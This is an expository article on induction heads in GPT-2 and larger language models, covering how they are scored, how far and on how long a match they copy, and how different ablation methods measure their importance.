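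Induction heads form at different depths in different models, not always in the middle. In the attention-only models that Olsson and colleagues trained, they formed in the last layer. In their models with MLPs and five or six layers, they formed more in the second-to-last layer. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most formed before the halfway point. Wang's top five heads in Pythia-2.8B, a 32-layer model from another family, are earlier still, with four in layers 3 to 6 and one in layer 13, for an average depth of 21 per cent. The two-step circuit only requires the previous-token head to be in an earlier layer than the induction head, so the induction head doesn't have to be halfway up.

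Neel Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* covers about 40 open models, using the same kind of score as Wang. It shows each model as a heatmap with one cell per head, layers running across and heads running down. This makes it easy to see which layers contain induction heads and whether the model has a few strong ones or many weak ones. Colours are less useful than numbers for ranking heads with similar scores.

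Adler and colleagues list the scores of 20 heads in GPT-2 small. They chose the heads by a different measure, which compares a head's output with its average behavior. L5H1 and L7H2 are not among the 20. The nine highest scores are below.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Role |
|---|---|---|
| L5H5 | 0.93 | Induction head |
| L6H9 | 0.92 | Induction head |
| L7H10 | 0.90 | Induction head |
| L9H9 | 0.45 | Name mover |
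| L9H6 | 0.44 | Name mover |
| L10H0 | 0.35 | Name mover |
| L10H6 | 0.28 | Backup name mover |
| L10H10 | 0.15 | Backup name mover |
| L9H4 | 0.06 | Uncertain |

The remaining 11 heads score 0.02 or less. *Interpretability in the Wild* named the name movers for attending to an earlier name and copying it to complete a sentence. Their scores show that they also attend to the right token some of the time on random text. The gap between 0.45 and 0.90 makes the three induction heads easy to tell apart from the name movers, but a list of all 144 scores might contain heads in between.

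### Why the list can change

Any list of induction heads requires a choice of where to stop. Olsson and colleagues found a clear group of heads that scored far above chance, but the group had no sharp boundary, especially in their larger models. Of the 20 heads for which Adler and colleagues give scores, three pass a cutoff of 0.5, five pass 0.4 and eight pass 0.1. Taking the top five avoids choosing a cutoff, but five is just as arbitrary. Five heads make up 3.5 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small and 0.7 per cent of those in GPT-2 large. Wang does not give scores for the larger models, so the sixth head in GPT-2 large may be almost as strong as the fifth.

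The length of the block also affects the scores. An induction head has to attend 24 positions back when the block has 25 tokens, and 127 positions back when it has 128. A head that does better with nearby matches would therefore move down the ranking as the block gets longer. Short blocks also raise the chance score. A head that attends uniformly scores about 0.027 with 25 tokens, five times as much as with 128.

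Repeating the block more than once changes the scale of the score. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 tokens four times, so a token in the fourth copy has three correct places to attend to. They describe the score as the average of the attention pattern's entries for all such places. If we take this literally, even a perfect head could score only 0.5, because the attention from each token sums to 1 and repeated tokens have two correct targets on average. A cutoff from their experiment would therefore be too low for a test with two copies.

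The tests also used different tokens. In Wang's blocks, obscure fragments were as likely as common words, while Olsson and colleagues left out the most common and the least common tokens. A head that matches familiar words better than obscure fragments would probably do better on Olsson's test. Scores on random tokens may also fail to show which heads matter in a particular sentence. L7H10 scores 0.90, for instance, but *Interpretability in the Wild* did not include it among the induction heads in its circuit for completing sentences with names.

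Different methods mostly agree on the heads in GPT-2 small. Three of Wang's top five, L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10, also score at least 0.90 in the measurements by Adler and colleagues. When Adler and colleagues repeated passages of real web text instead of random tokens, the heads whose behavior changed most were L6H9, L7H10 and the other two on Wang's list, L5H1 and L7H2. Wang also grouped the heads by their composition scores, which are computed from the weights without running the model on any text, and the five heads landed in the same group of 30 in all ten runs of the grouping algorithm. For GPT-2 medium and large, the weights provide the only cross-check on the lists.

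### What an attention pattern can prove

A bright stripe shows where a head attends but doesn't show how much the head changes the prediction. Even an attention weight of 0.93 has little effect if the OV circuit's output for B's position is small or points in an unhelpful direction. Later layers can also cancel the head's output.

Researchers at Redwood Research tested how well an idealised stripe accounts for a head's effect in two-layer attention-only models. They replaced the induction head's attention scores so that it attended only to the first token and to the tokens after exact matches. This recovered about 65 per cent of the loss difference that ablating the head would cause. Fixing the previous-token head's attention exactly one position back recovered 99 per cent. So even in a tiny model, the stripe leaves out a substantial part of what the induction head does, such as matching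 more than one token.

Heads with low scores can also matter together. In a made-up example, 50 heads with scores of 0.1 put more total attention on the right tokens than five heads with scores of 0.9, but none of the 50 would make a top-five list. This is a bigger concern in GPT-2 large, which has 720 heads, than in GPT-2 small. The score also misses every head that helps at an earlier step, such as the previous-token head L4H11, whose prefix-matching score would be near zero.

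Ablation is a more direct test of which heads do the copying. Ablating the top five heads removes 61 per cent of the induction gain in GPT-2 small, but less than 5 per cent in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. So although the heads listed for the larger models attend to the right place, they are not a small set that copying depends on.

Which heads matter also depends on the ability being explained. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) ablated heads in Pythia-6.9B and tested the model on tasks that it had to infer from a few examples in the prompt. Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy little more than ablating random heads, while ablating another kind of head, which carries a compact representation of the task, reduced it much more. A high prefix-matching score is therefore not a general measure of a head's importance. The result does not suggest that the induction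 heads failed to copy, since the tasks required more than repeating a string.

### How active are induction heads on ordinary text?

Random blocks give induction heads something to copy at nearly every position, unlike ordinary text. To study this difference, Adler and colleagues measured how far each head departs from its average behavior. Using about 2 million tokens of web text, they estimated how strongly each head attends, on average, from one vocabulary token to another, and what it reads from the attended token. They used these averages to predict the head's output in a given context from which tokens are present, ignoring their order, and called this prediction the mean field. The deviation is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the head's real output and the prediction. It is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

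On ordinary web text, the induction heads' deviations were in the bottom third of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. When 128-token passages were repeated, deviations in the second copy rose most in L5H1, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10, by between 0.48 and 0.64. But the deviation of L2H7, an early head that carries information about position, fell from 0.395 to 0.166.

A low deviation means that a head's output is predictable from the tokens in the context. The natural explanation for induction heads is that they attend to BOS most of the time and become active when text repeats, but a head that always writes the same large vector would also have a low deviation. Even a head that is inactive at most positions could be very useful at the few where a name or phrase recurs.

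A second ranking in the same study places L5H5 ninth, L6H9 fifteenth and L7H10 seventeenth out of 144 on ordinary text. Adler and colleagues averaged each head's output over all occurrences of each token, then removed the part common to all tokens. When a head is inactive at most positions, that common part probably makes up most of its output. Removing it leaves the smaller part that varies with the current token, which is where copying would show up. The two rankings are therefore compatible, despite their apparent conflict, because induction heads behave predictably at most positions but the remaining part of their output is hard to predict from average behavior.

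The study also split each head's deviation into a part from unusual attention and a part from unusual content at the positions it attends to. Attention accounts for about 60 per cent of the deviation in L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10, compared with 31 to 46 per cent in the five name movers. This supports treating the name movers as a different kind of head, even though some of them have fairly high prefix-matching scores. An induction head deviates mainly in where it attends, because the right position depends on the earlier tokens in the text.

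The heads that carry out the earlier steps of copying are far more predictable. L1H0, L2H3 and L2H5, which give between 18 and 33 per cent of their attention to the previous token on repeated random text, are among the 15 heads with the lowest deviations. So are several duplicate-token heads, including L0H5. Adler and colleagues suggest that this reflects a division of labor. Early heads record simple facts, such as which token came before, in the same way at every position, because they run before the model has computed which facts will be relevant. Later heads then retrieve the relevant one. This is consistent with the two-head circuit, but a low deviation alone does not show that an induction head uses the output of a particular early head.

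To test how much token order matters to the whole model, Adler and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 60 prompts, each with 12 random tokens followed by a repeat of part of the sequence. The model's top prediction was the right next token in 95 per cent of cases. Shuffling the earlier tokens raised the loss by 7.09 nats, compared with 0.20 nats for random text without a repeat. If the model only kept track of which tokens had occurred, its loss would not have risen so much. Replacing every head's output with its order-free prediction raised the loss by 9.19 nats on copying and 2.36 nats on ordinary text. Because this replaced all the heads at once, it measures how much GPT-2 depends on attention to specific positions, but not how much of that dependence is due to the five induction heads.

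## How far back, and on how long a match, does the copying work?

Lengthening the block in the repeated-block test both lengthens the repeated passage and moves the first copy further away. To see what limits the copying, we need to separate three lengths. The distance is the number of positions between a token and its earlier occurrence. The span length is the number of consecutive tokens that repeat. The match length is the number of consecutive tokens, ending with the current one, that are the same as the tokens just before the copying target.

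Suppose "red blue green" occurs at positions 10 to 12 and again at positions 400 to 402, after different words. The distance is 390 and the span length is 3 throughout, but the match length is 1 at the second "red" and 2 at the second "blue". In Wang's test, the distance and the span length are both 128, and the match length rises from 1 to 128 over the second block. Only the first position in that block has a single-token match, so prefix-matching scores from this test mostly measure how heads behave on long matches.

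### Copying one token at a time

At the second A, an induction head raises B's logit. Once B is the current token, the same head attends to the C that followed an earlier B and raises C's logit. By repeating this step, the two-head circuit can copy a span of any length without a counter or a stored copy of the whole passage. In Lieberum's GPT-2 XL example from Olsson and colleagues, L21H20 follows a repeated paragraph in this way.

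In *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, Luick (2024) gave GPT-2 XL repeated blocks of 64 random tokens, shrank the input vector at one position by a few per cent, and measured how far the residual stream moved at every other position. He measured this after every attention layer and every MLP, at 96 points across the model's 48 layers. In the early layers, the strongest response in the second copy was 64 positions later, at the same token. In later layers, it was 63 positions later, at the preceding token. GPT-2 XL predicts the changed token from that position, so the shift marks the onset of induction.

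The shift was smooth and took place between points 30 and 60, or roughly layers 15 to 29. L21H20, the head in Lieberum's example, writes to the stream at point 43, near the middle of this range. The smooth shift suggests that heads in many layers build up the copying signal together. However, the measure counts any movement of the stream, including movement that doesn't affect the prediction.

When GPT-2 generates text, it copies one token at a time, and each token it picks becomes the next query. A wrong token can therefore end the copy, so long copies are more likely to fail than short ones. If GPT-2 picks the right token 99 per cent of the time, it completes a 10-token copy 90 per cent of the time but a 100-token copy only 37 per cent of the time. The block test doesn't show this problem because its prompt already contains the second copy, so an error at one position doesn't affect the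 query at the next.

Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, varied the span length while keeping the text between the copies fixed. They gave GPT-2 small a short story in which a woman writes down a list of nouns, takes a break, and reads the list again. They measured recall as the average loss on the second list as a percentage of the loss on the first, leaving out the first noun of each list. With 26 tokens between the lists, GPT-2 recalled lists of 3, 5, 7 and 10 nouns about equally well, whereas people usually do worse as a list gets longer.

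For lists of 10 unrelated nouns, the loss on an identical second list was 2 per cent of the loss on the first. It was 58 per cent when the second list had the same nouns in a different order, and 96 per cent when the nouns were new. Suppose the loss is 15 bits per noun on the first list. Then 2 per cent is 0.3 bits, which means a probability of 81 per cent for the right noun. A model that retained the ten nouns but not their order would have a loss of at most 3.2 bits per noun, or 21 per cent. GPT-2's loss on reordered lists is much higher, presumably because it assigns high probability to the original order.

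### How attention thins out in a long context

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so every extra position takes some weight away from the target. If the target has a score of $s$ and $n$ other positions all score 0, the target's weight is

$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n}$$

With $s = 8$, $e^s$ is about 2,981, so the target gets a weight of 0.94 against 200 competitors and 0.75 against 1,000. To keep the weight at 0.94 against 1,000 competitors, the head would need a score of 9.6, because multiplying $n$ by 5 has the same effect as lowering $s$ by $\ln 5$, or 1.6.

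A modest loss of attention can change the prediction a lot. Suppose a head would add 15 to the right token's logit if it put all its attention on the target, and the other 50,256 tokens have logits of 0. An attention weight of 0.94 then gives the right token a probability of 96 per cent, while a weight of 0.75 gives it about 60 per cent.

Dilution depends on how many positions the head can attend to, not on the distance to the target. At position 1,000, the head can attend to the same number of positions whether the match is 10 or 900 tokens back. If it did worse on the distant match, the cause would have to be something other than dilution, such as position information in its queries and keys.

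Adding a BOS token for attention to rest on does not prevent dilution. If BOS scores 6 in the example above, the target's weight falls to 0.83 with 200 ordinary tokens and 0.68 with 1,000, because BOS takes some of the attention. The weight on BOS is also diluted. When there is no match, BOS gets 67 per cent of the attention with 200 ordinary tokens but only 29 per cent with 1,000.

A head can largely avoid this problem by giving ordinary tokens scores far below that of BOS. Lowering their scores from 0 to −3 is equivalent to dividing their number by 20. The target then gets 88 per cent of the attention against 200 tokens and 87 per cent against 1,000, and BOS gets at least 89 per cent when there is no match. So context length need not matter much in a trained head, but how much it does matter has to be measured.

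### Copying across several hundred tokens

The noun-list experiment is the most direct measurement for GPT-2 small. Armeni and colleagues kept the list at 10 nouns and put 26, 99, 194 or 435 tokens between the two copies. GPT-2's recall hardly changed. At the longest gap, a noun and its repeat are about 450 tokens apart, a little under half of GPT-2's maximum input. The result rules out a steep decline over the first few hundred tokens, but not a decline near the 1,024-token limit.

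The experiment also showed that this recall depends on the learned attention patterns. Shuffling the rows of GPT-2's query and key matrices raised the loss on a repeated list of 10 related nouns from 3 to 90 per cent of the loss on the first list. The shuffled model did no better on repeated lists than on reordered ones, so it had lost all information about the order.

Comparisons with people also suggest that GPT-2's copying fades unusually slowly with distance. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, collected people's next-word predictions for five texts made of repeated spans. GPT-2 and the participants made similar predictions when a span first appeared, but diverged once memory began to help. The researchers traced the difference to specific heads in a middle layer. When they added a recency bias that reduced these heads'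 attention with distance according to a power law, GPT-2 performed much more like people. Without this change, the heads' attention presumably declines less steeply.

Newer models don't always copy well over long distances. *Copy-Paste Language Models* tested ordinary transformers with 1.7 billion parameters on repeated random blocks and found that they did worse as the blocks got longer. With two blocks of 1,024 tokens, a model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats on the second copy, which is worse than the 10.8 nats from a uniform guess over its vocabulary. The prompt was well within the model's training length of about 4,000 tokens, so unfamiliar input length doesn't explain the result.

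This result may not carry over to GPT-2, or even to normal text in similar models. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) measured how well transformers predict the second token of a rare two-token phrase that has already occurred in the same document. Most such phrases are parts of names or technical terms. After further training on inputs of 16,384 tokens, the largest standard transformer predicted the second token well even when the first occurrence was very far back. Random blocks may be harder because they contain thousands of obscure tokens in combinations that no document would contain. Armeni's experiment used ordinary nouns in a coherent story, so it doesn't show how GPT-2 would handle random blocks at the same distance.

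### L5H1 needs a longer match than L5H5

GPT-2 small has two strong induction heads in layer 5, L5H1 and L5H5. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that L5H1 specialises in long matches, while L5H5 mostly needs only one matching token.

They started by training a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of all 12 heads in the layer, before the multiplication by $W_O$. Each feature is a vector of $12 \times 64$ numbers, 64 for each head. The length of a head's part, divided by the sum of the lengths of all 12 parts, indicates how much of the feature comes from that head. Among the ten features most associated with L5H1, they noticed many that were active only when at least two tokens matched, as when "A B C … A B" leads to C.

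They then tested this idea in two ways that did not rely on the autoencoder. In the first, they built prompts from random tokens with matches of different lengths and measured how strongly each head attended to the token to copy. L5H1's score rose from less than 0.3 to more than 0.7 when the match grew from one token to two or more. L5H5's score was already 0.7 for short matches.

The second test used real examples of long matches from the training distribution. In each example, a random token replaced either the token before the current one or the token before its earlier counterpart, so that only one token still matched. L5H1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, whereas L5H5 still scored 0.43. This is strong evidence that the heads differ, because the edit changed the match length but kept the current token, the target and the distance the same.

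A simple model shows how a head could have such a sharp threshold. Suppose that BOS scores 6 and that 1,000 ordinary tokens each score −3. If the current token and the one before it each add 4 to the target's score when they match, the target scores 4 on a one-token match and 8 on a two-token match. Its attention weight is 0.11 for one token and 0.87 for two, because only the two-token match outscores BOS. In another head, a match on the current token might add 7 and a match on the token before it only 1. The weights would then be 0.71 and 0.87, much like L5H5's. Both heads would perform equally well on nearly all of a repeated block.

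*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a write-up of a two-week project, "could not identify a clear difference between the different induction heads in gpt2-small". The project trained autoencoders on the queries and keys of individual heads, but reported detailed results for only one induction head, L5H1. Its query features mostly represented the current token, and its key features the token before. This supports the two-head circuit, but the project did not vary the match length, so it would probably have missed the difference that Kissane and colleagues found.

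One example from the project fits less well with the idea that L5H1 needs two matching tokens. The prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D" ends in the token " D", and the continuation to copy is "urs". L5H1 puts 63 per cent of its attention on "urs", even though the exact match is only one token long, since the earlier " D" follows " Mrs" and the later one follows " Mr". However, " Mr" and " Mrs" are closely related, so they may work as a partial match. The prompt is also only 12 tokens long, so few other tokens compete for attention. Replacing " Mrs" with an unrelated word would show whether the similarity matters.

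Other models don't always divide the work like this. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) studied a two-layer model without MLPs and, according to Kissane and colleagues, found long-match induction in both of its induction heads. In Mistral-7B, a much larger model, most heads that respond to a one-token match respond more strongly to a longer one. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compared the attention on matching positions with each head's average attention at the same distance, over 100 windows of 2,048 tokens. Without this control for distance, a general preference for recent tokens could distort the result. A two-token match drew more than twice as much attention as a one-token match, and a three-token match drew more still.

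### What happens when a token has occurred several times

One-token matches are common in ordinary text. About 60 per cent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages for training language models, also occur in the 4,000 or so tokens before them, according to *Copy-Paste Language Models*.

Multiple earlier occurrences strengthen the copying if they all had the same successor. In the dilution example without BOS, one match with a score of 8 gets a weight of 0.75 against 1,000 competitors. Four such matches get a total weight of 0.92, and since they all hold the same token, their contributions to its logit add up.

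If earlier occurrences of a token were followed by different tokens, the head splits its attention between those successors. Suppose that A was followed by B once and by C once. With equal scores, B and C each get 43 per cent of the attention, and the head raises both logits. A longer match can shift attention towards one of them. If the token before A also matches in B's case, and this adds 2 to B's score, B gets 85 per cent and C gets 11 per cent.

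GPT-2 small can resolve this kind of conflict between matches. Commas separate the words in the noun lists, so GPT-2 predicts each next noun from a comma. Every comma in the first list is a one-token match, and each is followed by a different noun. To predict as well as it does, GPT-2 must also use the noun before the comma. Armeni and colleagues did not trace which heads do this, but L5H1's sensitivity to two-token matches would suit it to the task.

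Induction heads in larger models differ in how they attend to repeated text. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row and examined the induction heads in layer 15. Head 1 attended mostly to the most recent repetition, head 6 to the first, and head 4 about equally to all of them. Head 7 also attended to the neighbours of the correct token. When the researchers scrambled the words in the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it.

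They then made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each one three times, in random order. Because the same words now occurred in three different orders, a head had to use the preceding words to find the right successor. Most of the heads attended mainly to earlier copies of the same version. Head 7 did so only after the first three phrases, which the researchers took as a sign of learning within the prompt. Part of the delay may have a simpler explanation, since a version has no earlier copy to attend to until it appears a second time.

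Softmax attention does not inherently favour the latest occurrence. Brösamle trained tiny two-layer models to recall pairs of tokens, then gave them prompts in which the same token had several partners. The standard transformers spread their predictions over those partners, while a variant that could attend only to the latest exact match always predicted the most recent one.

### Recall from a single repeated word

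Psychologists study human memory by asking people to recall a list of words and recording the order in which they name them. The lag is the distance in the list between one recalled word and the next. After recalling one word, people tend to recall its neighbours, most often the word that followed it, which is at lag +1. An induction head should produce a much sharper peak at lag +1.

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, tested this on models they trained from scratch with the architecture of GPT-2 small and medium. The prompt was a random ordering of 500 common tokens, followed by a repeat of one token from the middle of the list. This is a hard test because the match is only one token long, lies about 250 positions back and competes with nearly 500 other tokens. During training, the probability of the token that came right after the repeated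 token in the list (lag +1) rose about tenfold. Disabling the heads with the highest induction scores, about 5 per cent of all heads, removed the effect. Disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers weakened it much less, particularly in the models trained on more text.

The researchers also repeated the whole list of 500 tokens and measured each head's attention scores before the softmax. Many heads had scores that peaked at lag +1 and were still raised at the next few lags. In the models trained on Wikipedia text, the scores usually fell exponentially toward the background, with a time constant of 2 to 4 tokens. For example, if the score is 3 above the background at lag +1 and the time constant is 3, it is 2.1 above at lag +2 and 1.5 above at lag +3. After the softmax, the token at lag +1 would get 2.3 times as much weight as the one at lag +2 and 4.3 times as much as the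 one at lag +3.

The same heads also gave higher scores to more recent tokens in general, and this effect was stronger in models with larger position vectors. It could make copying worse at long distances, but the finding may not apply to OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on far more text. In the noun-list experiment, Armeni and colleagues trained their own 12-layer model on the same Wikipedia collection that Mistry and colleagues used. Its loss on a repeated list was 88 per cent of its loss on the first occurrence, compared with 2 per cent for OpenAI's model.

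In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated the single-word test on four larger models, each in a base version and one trained to follow instructions. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orderings so that associations between particular words would cancel out. The table gives the probability of the word at lag +1 in the base models, before and after disabling 100 heads.

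| Base model | Intact | 100 induction heads disabled | 100 random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

Even the intact models gave little probability to the right word. A single repeated word in a jumbled list is poor evidence that the whole list will repeat, and the base version of Mistral was more likely to repeat that word than to continue the list. Disabling random heads raised the probability of the right word in three of the four models, perhaps because some of these heads normally work against copying. In Gemma, doing so lowered the probability, as disabling the induction heads did. With only 30 heads disabled, though, the two conditions differed clearly in Gemma, where the right word had a probability of 0.21 per cent without the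 induction heads and 2.2 per cent without the random ones.

The models copied far better when the prompt made the task clear. Bajaj and colleagues gave the Llama and Qwen models lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and had them copy the tenth list. The instruction-following Llama predicted the correct next letter 98 per cent of the time. Disabling 50 of its induction heads reduced this to 28 per cent, while disabling 50 random heads reduced it only to 90 per cent. With 100 heads disabled, accuracy was 12 per cent for induction heads and 21 per cent for random heads, so the damage was no longer specific to induction heads.

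Matching a single token would not be enough for this task either. The letters came from a set of 25, so a letter in the tenth list had already occurred about ten times in the earlier lists and their copies, usually followed by a different letter. To find its place, the model also had to use other information, such as the preceding letters or the fact that the latest list was the relevant one.

### Inexact matches

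Tokens can match without being identical. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model than GPT-2, that match words by sound or meaning. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". An exact search would find no match, because "gleam" has not occurred before.

In the QK attributions, the strongest pair of features matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that followed an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copied the line break as usual, and only the matching was inexact. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, family relationships such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two different lists.

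GPT-2 small also shows hints of inexact matching. One of the key features that *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* found in L5H1 covers both "fr" and "st", and " Mr" may have partly matched " Mrs" in the Dursley example. These similarities are much simpler than rhyme or translation. In Haiku 3.5, early induction heads mostly match identical tokens, while those in the middle layers more often make inexact matches.

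## How much copying is lost when induction heads are switched off?

In an experiment that Wang published in August 2026, switching off the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small removed 60.8 per cent of the induction gain, and switching off 30 heads, including those five, removed 94.7 per cent. Switching off the top five removed only 4.7 per cent of the gain in GPT-2 medium and 3.6 per cent in GPT-2 large. Interpreting these figures requires knowing what "switching off" means, because researchers use several methods that leave different parts of a head's function intact.

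### Changing what a head writes

Let $z_t = \sum_j A_{tj} v_j$ be a head's weighted average of value vectors at position $t$, before the multiplication by $W_O$. Four interventions replace $z_t$ with something else:

| Intervention | Replacement for $z_t$ | What the head still writes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | $\bar z$, the head's average over many inputs | The same vector for every input |
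| Resample ablation | $z'_t$, the head's value on another input | A normal output, but for the wrong input |
| Scaling | $g\,z_t$, with $0 \le g \le 1$ | The right output, but weaker |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but it removes more than the head's response to the text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and a variation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Later layers were trained with the average present, so removing it can harm predictions in ways unrelated to copying. Wang used mean ablation for this reason. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) makes zero ablation milder by leaving the BOS position unchanged, since that position is the same for every input and heads may read from it when no other token stands out.

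The effect of mean ablation depends on which outputs are averaged. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* computes a separate average for each position, while Wang takes one average over all positions and prompts. With repeated blocks of a fixed length, the average for each position would differ between the first block and the second, so the head's output would still signal that a repeat had begun. This matters in GPT-2 small. When *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) replaced induction heads' outputs with their average over the repeated half of the text, certain neurons in the last layer responded almost as usual. Wang's average mixes both blocks, so it probably contains a weaker version of this signal, but it can't indicate which token to copy.

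Resample ablation keeps a head's output realistic by replacing it with the head's output on another input. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) ran 25 inputs together and took each replacement from another input in the batch. With this method, an induction head may raise the logit of a wrong token, which can do more harm than removing the head's output.

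Scaling can weaken a head by any amount, up to full ablation. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) multiplies the head's output $z_t$ by a number between 0 and 1, just before $W_O$. The head still attends to the same positions, and a factor of 0 is the same as zero ablation.

Programmers can easily ablate the wrong values. Code for GPT-2 usually stacks the $z_t$ vectors of a layer's heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Each head has its own 64 entries before this multiplication but not after it, because the matrix mixes them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes existing code that zeroed 64 entries after the multiplication, which removes a slice of every head's output instead of one head. On a copying task, the effects this code measured for GPT-2 small's 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones. The two lists of the five most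 important heads had no head in common.

### Changing where a head attends

Attention knockout stops a head from attending to a chosen set $R$ of positions. We set the scores for those positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero. *Back to the Question* (2026), which uses the method on models that process images and text, notes that the model's parameters and all other attention connections stay the same.

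The head's remaining weights do change, because they still have to sum to 1. As *WISH* (2026) derives, the new weight on an unblocked position $k$ is

$$A'_{tk} = \frac{A_{tk}}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_{tj}}$$

Suppose an induction head gives 90 per cent of its attention to the token to copy, 8 per cent to BOS and 2 per cent to other tokens. Blocking attention to the token to copy raises BOS's share to 80 per cent and the other tokens' share to 20 per cent. The head then writes ten times as much from those other tokens, so the knockout adds some noise as well as removing the copying.

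Forcing attention onto BOS avoids most of this noise by setting the weight on BOS to 1 and every other weight to 0. Value vectors at BOS are small, so the head writes little, much as it does when it finds no match. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly blocks attention to every position except the first and the current one, to remove a head's contribution while keeping the model in a fairly normal state.

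Comparing a full ablation of a head with a knockout of only its induction pattern can show whether the head is useful because it attends to earlier matches. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) made this comparison in two models larger than GPT-2, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. It zeroed the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, separately blocked only the induction pattern in the same heads, and compared both interventions with removing random heads.

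Ablating one head usually also changes where later heads attend. Pattern-preserving ablation prevents this by running the model twice:

```
Run 1: run the model normally and save every attention pattern
Run 2: run it again on the same input, but
       - set the chosen head's output to zero
       - make every head use its saved pattern
```

Pattern-preserving ablation removes what the chosen head contributes to the logits and to later heads' values, but keeps its influence on their queries and keys. It is therefore a poor test of a previous-token head. If we ablated L4H11 this way, the induction heads would still attend to the right token, because their saved attention patterns were computed with L4H11 active. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from full and pattern-preserving ablation, but we should not expect the two to agree for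 heads that mainly affect later attention.

The five-token example "BOS A B C A" shows how much the choice of intervention can matter. The table gives the probability of B after the last A when we intervene on the induction head at that position. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over prompts in which A, B and C trade places. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on "BOS A C B A". The head writes nothing when it attends to BOS.

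| Intervention | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Scaling by one half | 80% |
| Mean ablation | 31% |
| Zero ablation | 25% |
| Forcing attention onto BOS | 25% |
| Blocking attention to B | 6% |
| Resample ablation | 1% |

The vocabulary has four tokens, so chance is 25 per cent. Mean ablation leaves the probability of B slightly above chance because the head's average output still favors letters over BOS. Blocking attention to B and resampling both push it well below chance because the head still copies a token, but the wrong one.

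### Reading the share of gain destroyed

The losses below are invented to show how Wang's measure, the share of the induction gain that an intervention destroys, behaves.

| Invented case | First-block loss | Second-block loss | Gain | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 12.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | – |
| Copying gets worse | 12.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 50% |
| First block gets easier | 6.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 50% |
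| Both blocks get harder | 15.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 0% |
| Second block becomes harder than first | 12.0 | 13.1 | −1.1 | 110% |

The share can be zero even when the model is seriously damaged, and a share above 100 per cent means that the repeated block has become harder to predict than the first. Wang therefore also reports the two losses separately.

### The first ablations, in small models

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues ablated heads one at a time in models with one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without. They zeroed each head's output and kept the attention patterns fixed. They then compared the loss on the 500th token of ordinary documents with the loss on the 50th, instead of using the induction gain. This difference measures how much a model benefits from more context. In the small models without MLPs, almost all of the benefit appeared to come from induction heads.

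Ablation is easy to interpret in models without MLPs. When the attention patterns are fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions, apart from a final rescaling, so ablating a head just subtracts the terms that contain it. With MLPs, the effect is harder to interpret. Removing a head could disrupt a neuron by shifting its usual input, even if the head did nothing useful for the task. A neuron might also need input from either of two heads, so removing just one would do little. Olsson and colleagues considered their results only suggestive for models with MLPs, such as GPT-2. They had no ablations for their larger models, where testing every head would have taken much more compute.

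They also noticed that ablating most other heads seemed to increase the benefit from context. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or earlier text. If an ablation damages the model's general knowledge, earlier text improves its predictions more, so its score rises even though it is no better at using context.

Later work suggests that the result from small models doesn't extend to GPT-2 small. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* applied mean ablation to between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads in 12 models, including all four sizes of GPT-2, and measured the same difference in loss over 10,000 documents. In the smallest models, ablating induction heads had no clearly greater effect than ablating random heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating the heads that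 represent the task, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

This does not necessarily conflict with Wang's finding that the top five heads matter most in GPT-2 small, because 20 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 large is 144 heads. The loss on ordinary documents also falls for many reasons as the context gets longer, including exact repetition and the topic becoming clear.

### Switching off five heads, then thirty

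Wang averaged the repeated-block test over 32 prompts with blocks of 128 tokens. The experiment started from a "community" of 30 heads that Wang had found in the weights of GPT-2 small. The community contains the five strongest induction heads, the previous-token head L4H11 and 24 others. Wang chose it for ablation because the function of its induction heads was already known.

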